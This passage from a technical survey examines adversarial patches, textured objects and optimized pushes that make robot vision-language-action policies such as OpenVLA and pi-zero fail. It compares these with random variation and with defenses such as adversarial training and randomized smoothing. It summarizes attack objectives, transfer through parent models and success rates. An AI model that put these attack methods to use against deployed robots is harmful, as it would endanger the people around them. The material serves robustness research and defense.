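All three were effective on LIBERO. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and up to 100% with an optimized one. But a simpler patch, optimized only to make OpenVLA's output differ from the correct one, also caused failure in more than 99% of trials. The robot-specific objectives had a clearer advantage when Wang and colleagues computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world recordings and used it against versions trained for LIBERO. With patches that attacked movement along one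 axis, the failure rate on the Object suite was 61% for the simpler objective and 99% for the one that maximizes the action error.

On a real arm with one fixed camera, a printed patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA had been trained on few kinds of robot from few camera angles, so the optimizer could exploit what the model had learned about a robot's appearance.

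Lu and colleagues target an earlier stage of the network, the image features, which are the numbers that the visual encoder passes to the language model. Their patch pushes these features as far as possible from their values for the clean image, which does not require knowing the correct action. They chose features because different models seem to represent images in related ways. A linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's features from another's, so a patch that disturbs one model may well disturb the other. Other terms in the objective draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features match the instruction poorly.

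The results support this idea for related models. A patch computed on OpenVLA cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the best patch built with the objectives of Wang and colleagues reduced it to 41.25%. In a harder test with a patch computed from real-world recordings, success fell from 97% to 61.5%. Without the feature terms, it fell only to about 86%, while removing any other single component changed the result by at most 2 percentage points.

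The same method lowered the success rate of pi-zero, which has a different design and different training data, only from 92% to between 83.5% and 86%. Patches with the older objectives lowered it by at most 3.5 points, so the new patches probably did more than cover part of the scene. Still, an attacker who has only OpenVLA is a much smaller threat to a robot that runs pi-zero.

In the harder test, Lu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 80% to 21% when the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image. A defense tested against the 5% sticker in the mug robot's threat model might therefore fail against a sticker twice that size.

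### Why a new angle or lamp may not break the patch

Early adversarial images were fragile. A perturbation computed for one exact picture often stopped working when somebody photographed a print of it from a different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this for the attacker with expectation over transformation (EOT), the technique behind the toaster sticker. Each step of the optimization draws a batch of random viewing conditions, such as distance, rotation and brightness, and changes the pixels in the direction that helps most on average. For a patch meant to cause any failure, the goal is

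$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,A(x,\delta,t),y)\big]$$

where $T$ is the distribution of conditions and $t$ now includes lighting as well as placement. Domain randomization uses the same kind of average, but there the engineer adjusts the network's weights to lower it, while here the attacker adjusts the patch to raise it. If the engineer randomizes the lamp, the attacker can do so too.

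Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to color a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle". Their simulated conditions included any rotation of the object and light from half to twice the normal brightness. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled 82% "rifle", 16% as something else incorrect and 2% correctly as a turtle. A baseball colored to be classified as espresso was less effective, with 59% of photographs labeled "espresso" and 10% labeled correctly.

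"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", which introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), also concludes that defenses which randomly transform the image before classifying it are not secure, because the attacker can include those transformations in $T$, the distribution over which the perturbation is optimized. However, EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a more visible perturbation. If the conditions vary too much, no single pattern will work under all of them. Ordinary changes in angle and light can therefore weaken a patch, but an engineer can't count on them to stop it.

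### An adversarial object under real lamps

A flat sticker is hard to make out from the side, which matters when the camera moves with the robot's wrist. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore optimized the texture of a three-dimensional object. They attacked a policy that steers a gripper toward a can of soup, using a mustard bottle textured to attract the gripper instead. *Tex3D* (2026) similarly optimizes object textures against VLAs without changing the objects' shapes.

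In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared the object with a flat patch optimized in the same way. When the camera faced the patch almost directly, the gripper moved to the patch in 73% of runs and to the object in 78%. At viewing angles of 70 to 90 degrees, these rates fell to 11% for the patch and 34% for the object. Steep angles therefore make a flat patch less effective at drawing the gripper, even when the patch is optimized with EOT. But the robot still missed its goal in 44% of runs with the patch at those angles.

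For the real-world tests, they randomized the lighting while optimizing the textures, then printed a cube and a cylinder and put them in front of a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The robot's goal was the soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot missed its goal and the percentage in which it went to the adversarial object.

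| Lighting | A: missed goal | A: went to adversarial object | B: missed goal | B: went to adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, cube | 73.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Main test, cylinder | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Dim 1 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Dim 2 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Dim 3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Bright 1 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Bright 2 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
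| Changing during the run | 50.0 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Steady dim or bright light weakened the attack somewhat in setting A and hardly at all in setting B. Changing light from an LED monitor during the run helped the robot more, but the robot still missed its goal half the time. The rate of going to the adversarial object is better evidence than the rate of missing the goal, since bad light alone might make a robot miss. In simulation, an object optimized only to disrupt the policy drew the gripper in fewer than 0.1% of runs.

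The attack also worked when the adversarial object moved during the task, with the robot missing its goal in 60% of trials in setting A and 50% in setting B. With 40 to 70% of the object hidden, the robot missed in 57% and 50% of trials, respectively. However, the policy was a small network trained for a single reaching task, so these rates may not apply to a large VLA.

### Putting a printable patch into the training loop

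In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image. A printed sticker has to stay the same for the whole run. If one pattern makes the robot fail only in the morning and another only in the evening, an attacker who can alter the camera's images will use both, while an attacker with a printer has to pick one. Training against a printable patch therefore moves the maximum outside the averages:

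$$\min_\theta\;\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,A(x,\delta,t),y)\big]$$

Researchers have tried versions of both loops on VLAs. *RobustVLA* (2025) uses PGD to find faint changes to the images and recommends more steps per update, which takes more memory and longer training. Xu and colleagues fine-tune OpenVLA's visual encoder against a patch that they improve from batch to batch and periodically reset to random values. For the mug robot, the inner loop would also have to vary the lamp and the sticker's position and angle. Otherwise the robot would train against stickers that fail when moved, and an attacker who uses EOT would print one that keeps working.

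## Why random sampling misses what an attacker finds

The mug robot may need to train on far more random scenes and stickers than is practical before the damaging ones turn up, either because failures are rare or because a sticker has thousands of pixel values to set. If it could train on enough of them, it wouldn't need an inner loop.

### Rare failures

Suppose one lighting condition in a million makes the robot miss the mug, and the engineer draws 100,000 conditions at random. The chance that the draws include the failing condition is

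$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% would take about three million draws. Even if the condition does turn up, one failure barely changes the average loss.

Unlike random sampling, an optimizer can use the robot's error to guide its search. If the error grows as a lamp approaches a bad position, each small move shows which direction makes the error worse, and the optimizer may reach that position in a few dozen steps. Without a slope to follow, as when the robot performs perfectly everywhere except at one isolated setting, an optimizer does no better than random sampling.

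Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to search for failures without a gradient to follow. They tested simulated humanoids whose task was to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 random starting positions, and each trial showed only whether it fell. The team therefore trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using falls from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. With these predictions, they found a fall in about 33 trials, all from positions that random testing could also have drawn. The search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours on average.

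Uesato and colleagues also point out that it takes at least $1/\epsilon$ random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. A robot that passes 10,000 random tests could still fail once in 100,000. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) estimates such small probabilities with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six stages that each keep the worst tenth of the samples lead to an event with a probability of one in a million.

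### Many pixels at once

Harmful perturbations become extremely rare among random ones when an attacker can set thousands of values at once. Suppose the linear score from the three-pixel example has $d$ inputs with weights of the same size, and each input can move up or down by one unit. An attacker moves every input in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by $d$ units. A random perturbation moves each input up or down with equal probability, so most of the moves cancel out. The typical shift is about $\sqrt d$ units, the standard deviation of a sum of $d$ such steps.

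With four inputs, the worst shift is 4 units, a typical random shift is 2, and one in 16 random perturbations produces the worst shift. A 50 by 50 color patch has 7,500 inputs, so the worst shift is 7,500 units and a typical random shift is about 87, which makes the worst about 87 times as large.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, limits how often a random patch can do much better than this. If $S$ is the random shift, the probability that it reaches half the worst shift is

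$$P\big(S\ge d/2\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2(d/2)^2}{4d}\Big)=\exp(-d/8)$$

The $4d$ appears because each input has a range of 2, whose square is 4. For the patch, the bound is about $10^{-407}$.

Drawing more random patches barely increases the largest shift they produce. The largest shift among $n$ random patches averages at most $\sqrt{2d\ln n}$, which is 416 units for 100,000 patches, or less than 6% of the worst shift. For a billion patches, the bound is only 558 units. An attacker who has the weights can find the worst patch with one gradient, because the gradient's signs give that patch when the score is linear. A robot trained on random patches would therefore almost never see anything as damaging as an optimized one.

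### What the linear score leaves out

Real networks and real stickers differ from this model in ways that mostly reduce the attacker's advantage. The weights are not all the same size, and the ratio of the worst shift to the typical one is then

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

This is at most $\sqrt d$ and falls to 1 if a single pixel has all the weight. Randomized textures also don't set each pixel independently. A stripe changes many pixels together and may happen to resemble something the network responds to. A printed patch has to work from several angles, so the attacker can't control each camera pixel separately. A robot may also fail well before the score shifts by half the worst-case amount, which could be one reason even an ordinary patch made OpenVLA fail more often in the earlier experiment.

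A deep network's score is not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a result for classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat. To change the answer, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it. Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, and a perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. For the larger photographs used in the paper, this factor is about 400.

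Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for an attacker who can only combine $m$ random patterns. In an input with $d$ dimensions, this attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one that changes the classifier's output, which is only 10 times as long when $m$ is 1% of $d$. They tested this formula on four pairings of a network with an image dataset, with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$, and the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction. This confirms the formula for restricted attackers but is less direct evidence for purely random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the theory to more kinds of random noise and reports that it accurately predicts how deep networks respond.

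The formula gives only a rough idea of how much a patch's small area limits an attacker, because a patch is not a random set of patterns. The square patch controls about 5% of the numbers in OpenVLA's input image, so by this estimate its perturbation would have to be about 4.5 times as long as one spread over the whole image. The attacker can easily make it that long, since the patch's pixels can take any value.

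### When few things vary

A lamp and a camera have only a few settings, so the argument from dimension does not apply to them. Five scene parameters at ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, and a simulator can render them all. Any particular combination has a 63% chance of appearing in 100,000 random draws and a 95% chance in 300,000. Random sampling can cover the worst case when few parameters vary, as long as no failure lies between the chosen levels. But ten parameters at ten levels each give ten billion combinations.

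Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each of two directions. They covered this three-parameter range with a grid of 775 combinations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly, so the coarser grid had missed few failures.

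On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier was right 92.6% of the time on unaltered images, 60.9% on randomly transformed ones and 2.8% when a grid search picked the worst transformation for each image. Choosing the worst of ten random transformations cut accuracy to 20.1%, while 200 steps of gradient search cut it only to 62.7%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the gradient search could get stuck on the many small peaks in the loss. Random sampling worked better because the transformations had so few parameters.

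Training on random samples may not remove failures even after they have been found. Random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy under the worst transformation from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image removed more of the failures, raising accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet.

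Certain combinations of a few physical settings also make current robot policies fail more often. *Eva-VLA* (2025) reports that optimized changes to the objects in LIBERO scenes raised the failure rate of pi-0.5, a successor to pi-zero, from 4% to 86%. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a similar search over settings such as object and camera positions.

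### Errors under noise and errors nearby

Random noise can still reveal something about targeted attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Suppose a linear classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

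$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

With noise of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies are much farther away, typically $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. A classifier that fails on 1% of these large random changes must therefore also fail on a chosen change less than a twentieth as long. Ford and colleagues measured deep networks and found that most results were close to this linear prediction.

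A theorem that holds for any classifier implies that if the error rate under noise is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy images are no farther from an error than the distance given by the formula above. This limit grows slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48.

If errors under random noise and errors under small adversarial changes are linked, training on noise should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that noise training helped moderately against adversarial changes, and that adversarial training improved accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10. These benefits did not extend to every kind of change. Under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 55% of the time, compared with about 85% for an ordinary one. Both adversarial training and noise training also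 lowered accuracy in severe fog. On handwritten digits, adversarial training protected a network against small adversarial changes but did not improve its accuracy under noise.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 images that it had classified correctly, a network trained on random noise kept the right answer for 99.1% of random perturbations. Its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A network trained with PGD scored 99.6% on random perturbations and 46.3% under AutoAttack. The random-noise training changed each pixel value by at most about 0.03. Ford and colleagues saw more benefit from training on noise, perhaps partly because they used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4.

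### A guarantee from noise and voting

Noise can give a real guarantee if the classifier also uses it when making a prediction. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyzed, prediction works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
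2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common answer, or no answer if the vote is too close.

Let $p$ be the winning answer's share of the vote over all possible noise, and suppose it is more than half. No perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change the winner. A short perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one and the vote can change only so much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the vote changes most if the underlying classifier is linear, with its boundary at a right angle to the perturbation $\delta$. The winner's share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which reaches one half exactly when the perturbation has length $R$.

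This is the same distance as in the formula from Ford and colleagues. With noise of 0.1, a linear classifier with a 1% error rate has its nearest error 0.23 away from the image. At the same noise level, a 99% vote share guarantees that the winning class stays the same up to 0.23 from the image. A deep network may still make errors on images within that distance, but its wrong votes remain a minority.

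With noise of 0.25 and a vote share of 0.99, the certified distance is about 0.58. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with this much noise classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified distance of at least 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds because the vote share had to be estimated from 100,000 noisy copies. A prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

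A patch is far outside this guarantee. If all 7,500 of its numbers change by the full range from 0 to 1, the image moves by $\sqrt{7500}$, or about 87, which is 150 times the certified distance of 0.58. That distance is too small to cover even one color value changing from 0 to 1. With 100,000 copies, the procedure can certify at most about $4\sigma$, so covering the whole patch would take noise with a standard deviation of about 22 times the full brightness range. No mug would be visible through that much noise, so it is not surprising that smoothing does poorly against physical attacks.

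### Tolerating a small share of failures

If $\rho$ (rho) is the share of random perturbations that may give a wrong answer, the intermediate goal in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{P_{\delta}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\ne y\big)>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Gradient steps can't minimize this count directly, so the training algorithm draws random perturbations of each image and lowers the average loss over roughly the worst fraction $\rho$ of them. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk.

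With $\rho$ set at 1% in testing, 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images passed after training with the new method, compared with 82.3% after PGD training and 79.2% after training on ordinary random perturbations. The new method's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.8%, close to the 94.4% of an ordinary network. Under a PGD attack, however, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for PGD training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also notes that methods of this kind struggled to remain competitive against attacks.

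*PRBench* disputes the advantage under random perturbations. In its tests, 98.0% of images passed at the 1% tolerance after PGD training and 92.6% after training with conditional value at risk. These percentages exclude images that the network got wrong before any perturbation, which were more common after PGD training. Multiplying by accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images that passed, about 82% for PGD training and 83% for conditional value at risk.

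The calculation for the linear score shows why even a tiny tolerance can give up protection against an attacker. Patches that reach half the worst shift make up at most about $10^{-407}$ of random patches, so a tolerance of one in a billion would still exclude all of them. A 1% tolerance may be reasonable for the evening lamp, which nobody positions to make the robot fail, but an attacker who optimizes a sticker searches for the perturbations that the tolerance excludes.

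## Tests of random variation against targeted attacks

If harmful patches are as rare among random ones as the linear score suggests, a network trained on random patches should still fail against an optimized one. The cleanest test of this prediction used image classifiers instead of robots. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained the same small network in several ways, then computed new patches against each version. This is an *adaptive attack*, meaning the attacker optimizes it again for the defended model.

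### Random patches in training

The images came from CIFAR-10 and from a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each patch measured 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and had to stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it did not cover the object. The main versions of the network trained on:

- ordinary images without patches
- patches with random pixel values at random positions
- patches at random positions whose pixels an inner loop had optimized for 25 steps
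- patches with optimized pixels and positions, where the loop also moved the patch two pixels up, down, left or right if that raised the loss

For the test, Rao and colleagues computed a separate patch for every image, with full access to the network's weights. The attacker had three attempts per image and put each patch at a random position. The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10, in percent, for each attack length.

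| Steps in the attack | Ordinary training | Random patches | Optimized patches, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9 | 54.7 | 16.4 |
| 25 | 98.9 | 76.1 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 99.7 | 86.6 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 18.1 |
| 500 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 37.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 57.2 |

Training on random patches appeared to prevent nearly half of the errors when the attack ran for 10 steps, but almost none of that benefit remained after 1,000 steps. The training had made harmful patches slower to find, but they still existed for nearly every image. The search may be slower partly because it starts from a patch of random values, which this network had learned to tolerate, and needs some steps to move away from patches of that kind.

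A weak attack also makes the network trained on optimized patches look more robust than it is. Its error rate hardly changed between 10 and 100 attack steps but tripled by 1,000, so a test that stopped at 100 could have suggested that the error rate had levelled off. At 100 steps, increasing the number of attempts from three to 30 also raised the error rate from 18.1% to 33.0%.

In the full evaluation, an image counted as an error if the network misclassified it without a patch or if any of 33 attack attempts succeeded. Thirty attempts ran for 100 steps and three ran for 1,000. The next table gives the error rates in percent, again with patches at random positions.

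| Training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| Random patches | 99.7 | 69.2 |
| Optimized patches, one fixed position | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| Optimized patches, random positions | 60.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimized patches and positions | 39.6 | 7.4 |

On CIFAR-10, random patches gave no protection against this attack. On traffic signs, they lowered the error rate by 26 percentage points, while optimized patches at random positions lowered it by 84. When the attacker also searched for the worst position, the random-patch networks had error rates of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 79.9% on traffic signs, compared with 45.1% and 10.6% for the networks in the last row.

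A traffic-sign network trained on optimized patches in one fixed position did worse against patches elsewhere than a network trained on random patches all over the border. Rao and colleagues suggest that position may affect robustness more than the patch's content does. The order was reversed on CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that position always matters more. Still, optimizing the pixels is not enough if the training patches cover too little of what the attacker may do. A mug robot trained only with a sticker in the top left corner of its view could have the same problem.

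Training on patches did not reduce accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images. The error rate was 9.7% after ordinary training, 9.1% after training on random patches and 8.8% after training on optimized patches and positions.

The attack is harsher than a printed sticker because it computes a new patch for each image. Rao and colleagues also tried something closer to a sticker, a single patch designed to make the network assign all images to one class. With that patch, the error rate was 74.8% for the ordinary network and 9.1% for the network trained on optimized patches and positions. They give no figure for the random-patch network, which might have done better against this patch than against patches made for individual images.

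### Later tests on classifiers

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison, including random patches. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues tested the optimized-patch half in *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020). They used Rao and colleagues' code to train a larger network on photographs of objects such as cars, then attacked it with two methods that search for a patch's texture and position without access to the network's weights. The attacks could cover up to 10% of the image.

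With a single patch, one attack method fooled the ordinary network on 91.6% of the images it had classified correctly and the patch-trained network on 34.2%. For the other method, the figures were 99.6% and 75.4%. Splitting the same area into four patches raised the first method's success against the patch-trained network to 79.5%. Training on optimized patches helped here too, but much less against attacks that the training had not included.

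Cosgrove and colleagues also found a case where a network's ability to recognize partly hidden objects carried over to patch attacks. Their alternative network models each object as an arrangement of parts and ignores regions that fit no part. It had never trained on adversarial patches, yet the two single-patch attacks fooled it on only 7.8% and 18.0% of images. However, the protection came from the network's design, and neither attack used its weights. On traffic signs, where small details matter, the basic version classified only 61.7% of untouched images correctly.

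*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the training images did not help a patch detector recognize patches it had not seen before. This agrees with the 2020 result, but detecting a patch is a different task from classifying the object beside it.

### Pushing a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest comparison of random and optimized disturbances on a robot, although it does not involve images. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, they attacked the controllers of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with pushes, misleading steering commands and errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation.

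They began with a simple walking controller that had no view of the terrain. In simulation, the robot had to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. Four standard tests applied random pushes: a constant force, a force that changed every two seconds, the maximum force in a direction that changed every two seconds, and a shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The team then trained an adversary, a second neural network that observed the robot's state and chose the push at every control step. Training rewarded the adversary for making the robot tilt, shake and overload its motors, and penalized it for every moment the robot stayed up. The adversary made the robot fall in every trial.

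The 1,000 trials without a fall put the risk of falling from such random pushes below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but they did not measure the risk from deliberately chosen pushes. The adversary could also change its push much more often than the random tests did and could react to the robot's movements. Some of its advantage may therefore come from timing and feedback rather than the choice of force, though a real attacker would have those advantages too.

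Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the robot fall, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and part of the steering. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. For this comparison, the team limited the adversary to five changes per second and hid the robot's joint positions from it. The robot lasted an average of 1.38 seconds against this adversary, or about seven changes of push and command, compared with 4 to 11.5 seconds against the three successful volunteers. An engineer who tests a few disturbances by hand is therefore unlikely to find the worst ones.

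The controller in these tests had not trained with random pushes, so the tests show only that random testing missed its weakness. Shi and colleagues also trained a similar controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained a new adversary against it with the same force limit. The adversary still toppled this controller, but doing so took stronger pushes than toppling one trained without randomization. Random variation thus gave partial protection, as it did on the traffic signs. Further training against the adversary's optimized pushes raised the necessary force beyond what random training had achieved.

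The team also found the weakness in a more complex controller, which had helped win an underground robotics competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA and rarely failed in the field. On flat ground, a sequence of altered commands and orientation errors of at most 3 degrees made a real ANYmal robot lose its balance. Scaling the orientation errors down to 2 degrees made the attack fail, both in simulation and on the robot. Errors of nearly 3 degrees already occur when the robot walks indoors, so no single error was unusual, and the harm came from their order and timing.

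In simulation, the adversary could not topple the competition controller using only commands, only orientation errors or only forces on the feet, but it could with any two of these combined. Testing each kind of disturbance separately would therefore have missed the weakness. After more training in which it faced the adversary 5% of the time, the controller withstood a newly trained adversary with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its walking speed stayed about as accurate as before.

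It is uncertain how much of this applies to the mug robot, because a push has two components at any moment, while a sticker has thousands of pixel values that stay fixed for the whole run. The walking experiments support the general point that a robot trained on random disturbances can still be vulnerable to optimized ones, but they cannot show how a vision system trained with randomization would respond to a sticker.

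### Random and optimized patches on camera-driven policies

Most experiments on robots that act on images vary the attack but not the training. They test the same undefended policy with a random patch and an optimized one, then compare the failure rates. The gap shows how much an attacker's patches differ from anything a robot would see in randomized training.

Xu and colleagues compared random and optimized patches on three policies. Their attack optimizes a patch to change the visual encoder's output as much as possible and disrupt its match with the instruction. On OpenVLA, the average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites was 25.3% without a patch, 46.7% with a random patch and 100% with an optimized one. The team also examined examples of the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image the model draws on most. In these examples, attention linked words in the instruction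 mainly to the arm and the objects. A random patch left this largely intact, but most of the attention moved to the patch when it was optimized.

An attacker can do better than a random patch without the robot's weights. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) optimized patches using only the robot policy's parent, the public vision-language model it was built from. OpenVLA and a similar policy, UniVLA, both descend from Prismatic-7B. The patch is meant to corrupt the parent's description of the image and remove evidence for the objects, attributes and positions named in the instruction. During optimization, the team used expectation over transformation (EOT) with random angles, brightness and noise. Both the optimized and the random patches covered 5% of the image, and the optimized ones appeared at random positions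 during testing.

On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 79.4% of trials without a patch, 66.2% with a random noise patch and 39.0% with the optimized patch. A plain gray patch gave 62.0%, about the same as random noise, so the random patch probably lowered success mostly by hiding part of the scene or simply being there. The gap between the optimized and random patches was smallest on the Long suite, at about 8 percentage points. Pang and colleagues point out that long tasks fail for many reasons other than a misread image. OpenVLA also failed half of these tasks without a patch and nearly four fifths with a random one, which left fewer successes for the optimized patch to prevent.

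They also computed patches on a model unrelated to OpenVLA. Averaged over all four suites, OpenVLA succeeded in 48.7% of trials with such a patch, 49.0% with random noise, and 33.2% with a patch computed on its real parent. To be harmful, an optimized patch therefore has to match weaknesses that the attacked network shares with the network used to compute it, and being colorful or conspicuously structured is not enough.

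The effect on single movements was much smaller than on whole tasks. On a scale where 1 means the patch did not change the robot's action, the average was 0.52 with a random patch and 0.48 with an optimized one. Such small errors can compound, since a run may include hundreds of movements.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed their patches more realistically. They rendered a 25 by 25 cm patch in the simulated scene, under an object the robot had to handle, so that the robot's two cameras saw it from different angles and the arm could cover it. They computed the patch using a policy called FastWAM and reused it against four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which both choose actions and predict how the scene will change.

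The table collects average failure rates in percent from all three studies.

| Policy | Patch computed on | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Its own encoders | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Its own encoders | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| Pi-zero | Its own encoders | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |
| OpenVLA | Its parent | 31.3 | 51.0 | 66.8 |
| UniVLA | Its parent | 6.9 | 32.5 | 54.1 |
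| Pi-0.5 | Its parent | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| FastWAM | FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.8 | 64.8 |
| LaWAM | FastWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 58.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | FastWAM | 1.5 | 14.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | FastWAM | 3.8 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| Pi-zero | FastWAM | 7.0 | 23.8 | 75.8 |

For every policy except pi-0.5, the failure rate was 16 to 53 percentage points higher with the optimized patch than with the random one. Tests with random patches can be misleading. LaWAM, for example, failed less than 8% of the time with a random patch under the object but 58% of the time with an optimized patch in the same place, even though the attacker computed that patch without using LaWAM.

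Random patches still raised FastWAM's failure rate by 33 points and UniVLA's by about 26. A robot trained with random patches might well learn to cope with this part of the damage, which would help if someone left a brightly colored leaflet on the table.

The result for pi-0.5 is weak evidence that it resists patches, because Pang and colleagues computed the patch on PaliGemma, the model pi-0.5 was built from, and did not compute one on pi-0.5 itself. They suggest that the later training changed PaliGemma's internal representations too much for the patch to carry over, and that pi-0.5 smooths out disturbances because it produces its actions by removing noise from a rough plan in many small steps. However, the optimized scene changes mentioned earlier raised pi-0.5's failure rate to 86%.

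### Whether varied camera data protected pi-zero

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the optimized patch raised pi-zero's failure rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 62 for OpenVLA-OFT and 75 for OpenVLA. The team suggests that the difference comes from the variety of the training images. OpenVLA was trained mainly on images from cameras beside the robot, so an arm takes up much of almost every image. Its encoder may have come to rely too much on the appearance of an arm, and the optimized patches did tend to resemble parts of one. Pi-zero's training also included wrist-camera images throughout. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on such images only when its developers adapted the finished OpenVLA model, and the encoder may already have had the weakness by then.

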